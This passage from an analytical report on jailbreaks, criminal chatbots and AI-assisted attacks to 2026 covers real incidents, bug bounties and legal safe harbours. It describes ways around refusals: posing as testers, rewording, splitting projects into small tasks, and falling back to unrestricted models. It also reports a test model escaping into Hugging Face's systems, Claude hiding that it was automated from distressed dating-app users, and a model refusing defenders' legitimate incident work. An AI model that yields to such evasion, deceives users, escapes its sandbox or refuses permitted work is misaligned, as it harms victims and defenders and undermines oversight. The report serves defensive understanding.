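How much the silence shows depends on how likely people would be to stay silent if the tools worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the chatbots are useful or useless. The chance that they are useful, given silence, is then

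chance of silence if useful ÷ (chance of silence if useful + chance of silence if useless)

A reader might start with a 50% probability that the chatbots are useful. If they are useless, silence is almost certain, say 95%. On an open forum where people like to show off, the chance of silence might be only 10% if the chatbots are useful. Silence there lowers the probability that they are useful to 0.10 ÷ 1.05, or about 10%, so it is strong evidence that they are useless. In a closed gang whose members never post, the chance of silence might be 95% whether the chatbots work or not, so the probability stays at 50%.

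People on open forums would probably talk about any success with these tools, since the same members described how they used AI for spam websites, e-books and romance scams, sometimes in detail. Sellers would also have a good reason to advertise a beginner's success.

But some successful people do keep quiet. In the Cambridge study, one user in a 2023 thread about fake online models said that the few who succeed would never want to attract attention to themselves or their work. Dupont and colleagues similarly argue that valuable knowledge loses its value once competitors have it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the conversation may also have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube, though they would still expect a major advance to reach the forums eventually.

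These objections are weaker for beginners than for professionals. Beginners have few secrets to protect and often need to ask for help. Many criminal chatbots are also marketed to them. The forums are therefore fairly good evidence that, up to mid-2026, these services had not turned many beginners into capable hackers.

Forum posts are poor evidence about organised groups. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to people who carry out attacks for two ransomware groups. The servers held the 8,257 AI messages, stolen credentials and 46 versions of programs for encrypting victims' files. The number of messages doesn't show how much the AI helped, but it shows that criminals can use AI heavily without any of it appearing on a public forum.

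The forums have also changed since the Cambridge researchers looked for tools with AI built into them and found only trivial examples. The researchers don't mention AI Pentest Checker, which Trim advertised on a Russian-language forum in June 2026, before their extended sample ended. They may not collect posts from that forum, or the advertisement may not have been among the 575 threads they read. In October, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the security firm Bitsight had found another autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums, and that talk about AI agents had risen by 67%.

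## What part have jailbreaks played in real attacks?

In the best-documented attacks of 2025 and 2026, attackers usually used a mainstream model directly and lied to it about what they were doing. Investigators traced none of these attacks to a criminal chatbot such as WormGPT, and they rarely found that an attacker had used a jailbreak from a public post.

### Searches that found little

Lin and colleagues found no real phishing or malware that matched the output of the services they tested. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the closest email scored 0.64 and the closest page 0.84, below the 0.9 they required. They compared malicious programs by their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so this method could find only exact copies.

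Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* examines cases from the company's monitoring of customers' computers for break-ins. Staff had tagged 86 cases between July 2025 and June 2026 as involving AI. When researchers reread them, they found that 25 were alarms set off by customers' own AI programming tools, and another 27 merely contained an AI-related word. The remaining 34 were real attacks, nearly all of which used fake AI sites or software to spread malware. Typically, someone searched for an AI coding tool and clicked on an advertisement that led to a convincing copy of the developer's site, where following the installation instructions installed malware. Attackers used Claude as bait most often.

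The analysts then added four cases from their own investigations. In three of them, the attacker had used AI as a tool. Sophos classes all the other cases as attacks on people who wanted AI, so the tags had identified no attackers who used AI as a tool. Counting tagged cases is therefore a poor way to find criminals who use AI, although three cases in a year is still very few.

The clearest of the three cases began with a break-in at a financial company. The attacker installed a remote access trojan controlled through a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service. Sophos found the source code in a public repository, where the project's history listed a human and Claude as contributors. Sophos reports no jailbreak, and the attacker may not have needed one, since the repository described the program as a way to manage its developer's own Windows computers, which is a legitimate purpose. Plenty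 of ready-made trojans would have done the same job, and Sophos' software flagged this one as soon as it reached a monitored computer.

Another of the three was a ransomware attack in which the scripts contained the kind of tidy comments that language models write. Sophos considers the evidence of AI use circumstantial. The ransomware was crude and encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand. In the third case, the attacker used Cursor, a commercial programming assistant, to develop and test ways of avoiding detection.

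Sophos also cites leaked chats from The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, in which someone recommended an uncensored version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to members in April 2026. The publisher of that version had removed the model's refusals by abliteration, the same technique hobbyists use. The chats are a rare direct link between free uncensored models and a working criminal group, but Sophos does not connect the model to any particular attack.

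Casework like this would miss most of what attackers ask a chatbot, so the more detailed evidence comes from the developers.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In an August report, Anthropic (2025) described criminals using Claude to sort stolen data, run a shop for stolen payment cards, write romance scams and supply false identities. An extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, attracted the most attention. One attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break in, choose which data to steal and write the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. In standing instructions, the attacker told Claude that this was authorised security testing.

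The same report described a ransomware seller who charged between $400 and $1,200 for programs written with Claude. Anthropic believed the seller could not have written the difficult parts alone. If so, AI let the seller make and sell ransomware. The customers may have gained less, because criminals who couldn't write ransomware could already buy it from other people.

Three months later, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decisions. The attackers had posed as employees of a security company and divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked routine on their own. Claude also produced false results, such as passwords that did not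 work, so the attackers had to check its output.

Pretending to be a security tester is a form of role-play, which hobbyists had used for years. But there is no sign that either attacker copied a particular prompt, and posing as a tester is an obvious thing to try on a model that helps with legitimate security work.

### The breach of Mexican government networks

The fullest account of a jailbreak in a real attack comes from Mexico. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports the security firm Gambit's findings that an attacker compromised at least nine public bodies and copied 150 gigabytes of data between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The 195 million stolen records outnumber Mexico's population of about 130 million, so some people must appear in several databases.

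The attacker first told Claude that the work was a bug hunt, in which outsiders look for flaws and report them to the owner. SC Media reports that Claude identified 20 flaws and helped write programs to exploit them. Claude objected when the attacker wanted to delete logs and command history, which would hide the intrusion. The attacker then rephrased the requests as authorised security research, and Claude complied.

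Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Claude warned the attacker early on about apparent malicious intent, but eventually ran thousands of commands on government networks. An Anthropic representative said the attacker had kept probing until a jailbreak worked. In *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), Oasis Security reports that its researchers found conversation logs on the attacker's servers with jailbreak attempts and repeatedly reworded prompts.

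This all suggests that the attacker worked out the method by persistence and didn't buy it from a seller. Rewording requests until one worked took more effort than pasting in a prompt, but people in Shen and colleagues' 2023 collection did it too.

It is less clear what the attacker could have done without Claude. Expert Insights describes a mixture of manual hacking and AI-assisted automation that made the intrusion much faster. Someone who could do part of the work by hand might eventually have got into some of the same networks, though perhaps not nine organisations in two months. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have denied being breached. The logs are good evidence of how the attacker used Claude, but they don't show whether all the stolen data was genuine.

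Sophos saw the administrator of Rehub, a criminal forum, post about how the attacker had used Claude, which started a discussion among members. Criminals who had never visited a jailbreaking forum could learn there that the method was worth trying.

### Splitting the work into ordinary requests

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they aren't typical of misuse. The report gives more detail on what attackers achieved than on how they got past refusals, but some cases are informative.

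The best comparison of methods comes from an Iranian user who was making spyware for use against other Iranians. When the user openly asked for something malicious, Claude refused nine times out of ten. Anthropic's guardrails were less effective when the user split the project into small web-development jobs across several sessions. The results, all from free Claude accounts, included fake login pages and a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots.

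Two surveillance units linked to the Iranian state had a similar experience. Claude refused direct requests to profile people or write propaganda, but often helped build the software that did the profiling. One tool, a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times app, collected the identities of social media users.

Splitting a forbidden project into smaller requests doesn't quite fit the usual idea of a jailbreak, because the model may be right to answer each request on its own. A filter that checks one message at a time can work as intended and still miss the project. Attackers also don't need a special prompt that a developer could find on a forum and block. If capable criminals mostly work this way, the number of jailbreaks that hobbyists post is a poor measure of how exposed a model is.

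In other cases, Anthropic mentions no refusals. It banned several people it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. In another attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Much of this resembles ordinary computing work, such as searching files, reading technical documentation and exporting data, so Claude may have had no reason to refuse.

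| Attack | Model | How the attacker dealt with refusals | Apparent source of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Claude | Posed as an authorised security tester | The attacker |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Claude | Posed as a security company and split up the work | The attackers |
| Mexican government networks, 2025–26 | Claude, with some use of ChatGPT | Claimed to be doing security research and kept rewording | The attacker |
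| Iranian spyware, 2026 report | Claude | Split the work into ordinary web development | The attacker |
| Slack-controlled trojan, 2025–26 | Claude | None reported | None reported |
| Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters associates, 2026 report | Claude | None reported | None reported |

Claude appears most often in the table partly because Anthropic has published so much about Claude's misuse, so this doesn't show that criminals use it most. The last column is also less certain than it seems, because an attacker who got an idea from a public post would look the same in the logs as one who thought of it independently.

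In examples published by Google, too, a plausible excuse worked better than a copied jailbreak. In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had pasted publicly available jailbreak prompts into Gemini, with a request for malware or something similar added at the end, and that these attempts had failed. Later that year, it described an attacker who was refused help, then received it after claiming to be taking part in a hacking contest.

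### How much did AI add?

Anthropic concludes from its 2026 cases that an attacker no longer needs to be sophisticated to carry out a sophisticated attack. Its best example is a French-speaking activist who targeted 42 political parties, media organisations and related groups in Europe, and broke into at least 14 of them. With Claude's help, the activist found and exploited a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, the website software, and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist also built a search engine for tens of millions of rows of stolen data and published it on the dark web so that anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

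The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. Some of the suspected ShinyHunters associates also switched to their victims' keys after breaking in, and one used a stolen key for about three weeks. Access was clearly valuable to these attackers, but Anthropic doesn't report that any of them bought or copied a jailbreak.

Anthropic says campaigns like these would have needed a team of skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible for the activist, given how much one person built, but the evidence is weaker for some of the others. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before these cases, and Anthropic says that every operation relied on familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. It also found that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

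Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. But an attacker whom Claude had refused could still have used other models. The UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The benefit of jailbreaking Claude, as opposed to having AI at all, was therefore the advantage of using a model a few months more advanced.

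The attackers stole keys and opened new accounts after bans when they could have downloaded a free model. This suggests that they valued the better answers they got from the paid models, but it doesn't prove that they needed them, because a stolen key also saves the cost of a powerful computer.

Anthropic has published a broader set of figures on 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to produce malware or other attack tools. This shows that such attempts are common, but not how many of the tools worked, how many of the account holders used a jailbreak, or how many people Anthropic failed to catch.

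### Scams, weapons and biology

Some scams need no jailbreak because the deception isn't visible to the model. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps that promised real people, then filled them with characters played by Claude and charged users to keep chatting. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 of these characters, at least 25,000 people talking to them, and about 2.36 million messages.

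The studio's system prompt read like the instructions for an ordinary companion chatbot. It told Claude never to admit to being automated and to make excuses when someone wanted a video call. Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that the person was seriously ill or in distress, but carried on with the role. The studio also hired real people for video calls, about one for every three AI characters.

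This is closer to paid role-play than to hacking. An uncensored open-weight model could probably have held many of the same conversations, and the studio could also have hired more people to write the messages, as romance scammers have long done. Claude made the operation cheaper and larger. Nothing in the instructions looked forbidden, so a public jailbreak would not have helped.

A group developing guided missiles in northern Yemen used Claude to write control software. Anthropic's guardrails blocked many requests, but the group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. It test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The group had its own engineering knowledge and hardware, so Claude was replacing some of its programmers. The group had also built simulation software that could run without Claude.

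The developer of a platform for life scientists avoided Claude's refusals by using another model. The developer resold access to Claude to researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. Such research can help vaccine developers, but can also make a virus more dangerous. The developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse, and later added a test that failed if any of those requests reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer was back within days.

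Anthropic does not accuse the scientists of intending harm, so this isn't a criminal AI service in the usual sense. But it is the clearest case in the report of a seller getting around refusals for paying customers. The seller switched models, an approach that is easier to maintain than a jailbreak.

Another researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and used only older or smaller Claude models because filters on the more capable ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judged that the models he or she used provided mainly clerical help. Even when guardrails don't stop someone completely, they can limit that person to much weaker answers.

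### Sexual images of real people and of children

A jailbreak that would hardly help a novice hacker can be enough to let someone harm a real person by turning their photograph into a sexual image. The image can do harm as soon as its maker shares it, whereas malware has to get onto a computer and a phishing email has to fool someone. The maker can also check the result just by looking at it, which takes no technical skill.

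Free methods have already caused this kind of harm. Reddit users jailbroke Gemini, a mainstream model, to undress women in images, and they shared their methods as hobbyists do. Storm-2139's customers also did much of the rewording of prompts themselves, although they depended on stolen keys. In both cases, the prompts mattered because the companies' image generators were supposed to refuse such requests.

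In early 2026, Grok's users didn't need a jailbreak to make abusive images, so some of the most widely available abuse came from weak guardrails on a mainstream product. Other people bought fake nudes, which were on sale before WormGPT was released. Paid services may have mattered more for fake nudes than for hacking, because the customer receives a finished picture.

Open-weight models appear to matter most for generating sexual images of children. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, reported that users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 they thought most likely to be illegal and judged nearly 3,000 criminal under British law. Offenders were mainly using free image software on their own computers, where no company could see or refuse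 their requests.

Those figures are three years old and come from one forum, so they can't show how people make such images now. Resecurity claims that the dark-web chatbot DIG AI can help produce them, which suggests that criminal services have entered this market too, but the claim doesn't indicate how many images came from it. No published count appears to separate images made with a jailbreak from those made with a free model or bought from a service.

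### Why past attacks may understate the risk

In 2023, jailbreaks gave attackers little hacking ability. When Lin and colleagues ran the criminal services' exploits against real call-centre software, none worked. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) tested far more capable models. The institute's researchers built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without deliberately adding a way in, and experts reviewed its security design. The researchers then asked OpenAI's models to break in.

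Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra also broke in, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That is less than the monthly price of any criminal subscription that Lin and colleagues found in 2023.

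The conditions favoured the models. The researchers had switched off OpenAI's guardrails against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A company with a good security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

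*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, found a similar jump on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rates as hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

The uplift from a jailbreak depends on how far the jailbroken model outperforms the best model that needs no jailbreak. Hypothetically, if a jailbroken leading model could get into 60% of small companies' networks and the best alternative could get into 25%, the jailbreak would add 35 percentage points. If neither could get into any, as was roughly the case in 2023, it would add nothing. On Zero Energy, an attacker limited to a model like GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed every time, so a jailbreak for GPT-6.2 Astra that left its abilities intact could have accounted for all of an attacker's success.

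Getting such a jailbreak is the hard part. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59

In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent. A few jailbreaks might work nearly every time and the rest never, and the provider might ban an account that keeps trying. Getting one answer is also very different from keeping a model compliant through a five-hour attack. Zhu and colleagues' early results suggest that jailbreaks impair a model more on long tasks than on single questions.

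Almost all the evidence about real attacks comes from models less capable than Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos in the period its 2026 report covers, and says their guardrails greatly reduce what they will do for an attacker. Every hacking case in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The cases therefore show what attackers did with the models they could persuade to help, which may be a poor guide to what they would do with the most capable ones.

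Attackers may not have to wait for a jailbreak, because an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between March and June 2027 if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute warns that its estimate of the gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

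## How do developers and authorities respond to each group?

Developers ban people for jailbreaking their models, but they also pay selected people to do it. They mostly close sellers' accounts and occasionally take sellers to court. Police have shut down forums where criminals trade, but at least one keeps reopening.

### Bounties and contests

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of filters that check both what users type and what Claude writes back. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody won the reward of up to $15,000. But the prototype filters refused too many harmless questions, which made them easier to defend than a product people would want to use.

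Anthropic then improved the filters and tested them on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the model took 23.7% more computing.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a week-long public contest to jailbreak a model into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got all eight answers, all in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time. The methods that worked included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones, all of which hobbyists already used.

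The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told people immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. It said it would use the results to improve them but did not list individual fixes. It discussed the bounty again in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduced the filters' successors.

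Later programmes have been more private. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) was invitation-only. When it ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks seen on public forums. OpenAI's first round, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set out the next two rounds. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

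| Announced | Model | What one jailbreak had to unlock | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Many topics related to weapons of mass destruction | $25,000 |
| August 2025, OpenAI | GPT-5 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026, OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Five questions on biology | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 and later models | A set biology challenge | $50,000 |

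OpenAI did not say whether anyone had won the GPT-5.5 reward before the increase, so it may have raised the sum because the task was too hard or just because it wanted more applicants. Entrants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which won't suit hobbyists who jailbreak models to publish the results.

The $50,000 reward is more than the highest estimate of what WormGPT's two known addresses received in the summer of 2023. But it covers only biology jailbreaks, so a jailbreak that writes phishing emails would earn nothing. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited the public to report safety problems through a broader programme but excluded jailbreaks, giving as examples those that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. The programme's top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. It does cover ways to evade account bans, and reports of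 these could help OpenAI keep sellers out.

### The Fable 5 bypass

The strongest government reaction to a jailbreak so far concerned neither a hobbyist nor a seller. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters against hacking. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Pliny soon claimed to have got past the filters using several AI agents together. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) accepts that the restriction failed. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic denied that the examples proved a real jailbreak of its core protections. The two sides may partly have meant different things by "jailbreak", since a jailbreak can unlock some forbidden answers but not the most dangerous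 ones.

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of their report and on 12 June banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

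Anthropic then found that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost no extra capability. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other researchers could check it because several of the models belong to other companies. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming more often. It opened a channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 and created a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

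Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4 so that companies and governments can agree on which jailbreaks are urgent. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other three factors. For example, a jailbreak that found the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score 0 today because every scanner can.

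A jailbreak scores highest for ease of access if it is already public and lowest if a trusted person keeps it secret, so posting a jailbreak makes it count as more serious. The scale covers hacking, and Anthropic's hacking filters leave out fraud and scams that don't involve malware, so it would miss much of what criminal AI services sell.

### Closing sellers' accounts

A developer can stop a wrapper by closing the account behind it. Google did this to Xanthorox. It disabled every account it could link to the service, along with the associated projects in AI Studio, Google's site for building programs on Gemini. Google doesn't report whether Xanthorox came back. The service also used other companies' models, so it may have kept running without Gemini.

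A developer has to notice an account before closing it. A hidden system prompt that tells a model to ignore its rules is a good clue because the wrapper sends it with every request. But sellers can reword their prompts, as the seller of the Grok-based WormGPT did, and Simonovich warned The Record that looking for these prompts could become a "cat-and-mouse game". In 2026, ThreatDown found that Kriminal was also using Grok.

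Cancelling stolen keys didn't stop the Storm-2139 network, so Microsoft went to court, where it could also take action against the website and the people involved.

Companies can also combine what they know. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. WhatsApp provided the lead, and OpenAI gave further evidence to other companies and the authorities. These scammers used ChatGPT directly, but sharing evidence could also work against a service like Kriminal, whose suppliers each see only part of the business.

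None of this reaches an open-weight model that a seller has already downloaded.

| Response | Wrapper around a commercial model | Open-weight model on the seller's server | Hobbyist's published prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer improves its guardrails | Works until the seller finds a new jailbreak | No effect | Works until someone rewords the prompt |
| Developer closes the account or cancels the key | Works until the seller gets another | No effect | Stops one user, but others can copy the prompt |
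| Court or police seize the website | Interrupts sales | Interrupts sales | Removes one copy |
| Police seize the server | Interrupts the service | Interrupts the service, but the model is still free to download | Removes one copy |

Guardrails can therefore push criminals to models nobody supervises, though forum members' complaints suggest that the switch costs them time and quality.

### Forum seizures and arrests

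Publicity seems to have shut down the first WormGPT without police involvement. But SOCRadar found that, the day after WormGPT closed, a seller was advertising Evil-GPT as the best alternative. Closing one service did little to reduce supply because a replacement was just a short program connected to OpenAI's API.

Seizing a forum affects many sellers at once, but they can regroup. The Record reports that police have repeatedly taken down versions of BreachForums and that criminals keep reviving it. Sellers offered both of the later WormGPTs there, and they offered MessiahGPT there in 2026.

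There appears to be no reported arrest for selling a criminal chatbot. The closest case is in Hackread's *Police Bust GXC Team, One of the Most Active Cybercrime Networks*. In May 2025, Spain's Guardia Civil arrested a 25-year-old Brazilian accused of selling malware and AI-powered phishing kits, which are ready-made sets of fake web pages. Criminals had used his products to steal millions from bank customers in several countries, so investigators had victims and losses to work from, whereas a chatbot seller is further removed from any particular theft.

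Enforcement may be getting easier in one respect. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that by the end of 2025 the market was settling around a few established sellers, and arresting one of them would disrupt it more than arresting one of many short-lived sellers. They also found that the market was thriving, so nothing done by then had seriously reduced it.

### Reporting chatbots to Poe and FlowGPT

Lin and colleagues ran the only test of what happens when outsiders report malicious chatbots. They told Poe and FlowGPT about the 198 free bots they had found there. Months later, about 87 of the 125 bots on Poe (70%) and about 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT (86%) were still available.

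The reports may not be why the 48 bots disappeared, since people sometimes delete their own bots and the researchers had no comparison group of unreported ones. The two sites therefore removed at most 48 of the 198. They could reasonably have disagreed with the researchers about some of the rest, because a bot could be listed after giving very few usable replies. They had no such reason to disagree about the free demo of XXXGPT, which its seller used to advertise a paid criminal service. It stayed on Poe from July 2023 to March 2024, although Poe's rules prohibit illegal activities.

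Most of the free bots ran on GPT-3.5, but OpenAI couldn't easily act against them because their traffic came through the hosting site. Cancelling that site's key would also have cut off its ordinary users. When people write prompts for a developer's model through another company's platform, that platform has to moderate them.

### The law on good-faith jailbreaking

Developers' terms of service generally forbid jailbreaking whatever the reason. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* points out that researchers may not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. It argues that fear of a ban or a lawsuit leads researchers to choose safer subjects and share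 results only with friends.

Researchers and their allies sought legal protection for testing AI by asking for an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing, largely because the section probably didn't apply. The obstacle for researchers was the companies' control over their own online services. An official stressed to IPWatchdog (2024) that the refusal was not a judgement on the research.

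The refusal therefore helped researchers in a way. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that using a jailbreak prompt, or opening a new account after a ban, doesn't by itself violate section 1201. Because this reasoning depends on the technique rather than the motive, it would presumably cover a seller's jailbreak too. Sellers' conduct can still violate many other laws, and researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

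The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't prosecute good-faith security research under that act. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, warns in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For instance, someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias may not be doing security research. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing.

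HackerOne (2026) launched a voluntary agreement in January under which participating companies promise not to sue good-faith AI researchers and to support them if someone else does. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control, and that OpenAI chooses its own outside testers. Anthropic accepts that researchers may publish flaws but wants notice first so that the two sides can agree on the timing.

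### Would criminals claim a safe harbour?

Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise two kinds of protection, or "safe harbour". The first would protect researchers from legal action if they follow the company's rules on reporting flaws. The second, a technical protection, would stop the company from suspending their accounts for the research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* adds that researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid causing harm.

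One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. They already tell models this, as the attacker in Mexico did. It is also hard to limit what counts as research. In the copyright case, two groups that manage copy protection for video discs complained that the proposed purposes were "effectively without any limit at all".

The legal protection is fairly safe from this kind of abuse because it depends on what a person did. A seller who runs a jailbreak for paying customers has not reported a flaw, so they would not qualify for the protection in court. The technical protection is riskier because the company has to decide whom to trust before it knows what they will do. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or charities could vet the accounts, or that companies could still suspend accounts but offer a transparent appeal.

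Vetting would keep out most impostors but also many hobbyists, who often don't belong to an institution and may not want to give their names. It would also create accounts worth stealing, like the ones ReliaQuest saw advertised. Appeals would suit hobbyists better and help criminals less, because a criminal's account would stay closed while someone read the logs.

### When guardrails refuse defenders

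Security teams need to handle the same code that attackers do. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* is named after the time these teams lose when a model refuses legitimate work. Its main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model, being tested with its guardrails removed, escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked a commercial model to help them investigate, and it refused.

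SANS, a security training organisation, explains that the logs contained real attack commands, which set off the guardrails. According to *When guardrails go wrong*, the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions, far too many to read comfortably by hand. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Cisco Talos points out that most organisations couldn't have done this at short notice.

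Cisco Talos recommends that security teams keep an unrestricted model in reserve and automatically send it whatever the main model refuses. The reseller of Claude to life scientists built much the same system to get around Anthropic's filters, so the method is practical both for security teams and for people evading a developer's safeguards.

Some attackers kept using Claude in 2026 despite its refusals, so the article is less convincing when it claims that attackers can avoid this penalty entirely by choosing a model that doesn't refuse. One incident also doesn't show how often refusals delay defenders. Cisco Talos advises organisations to measure their own refusal rates but gives no figures.

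Anthropic accepts that its filters block legitimate work. Fable 5's filters block penetration testing and exploit writing, which security professionals do every day, because the filters can't detect who has permission. They also block a large share of lower-risk requests as a safety margin. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals fewer blocks, with three levels of access. This makes vetting the person more important than filtering the request, and a criminal who buys or steals a vetted account would get past both.
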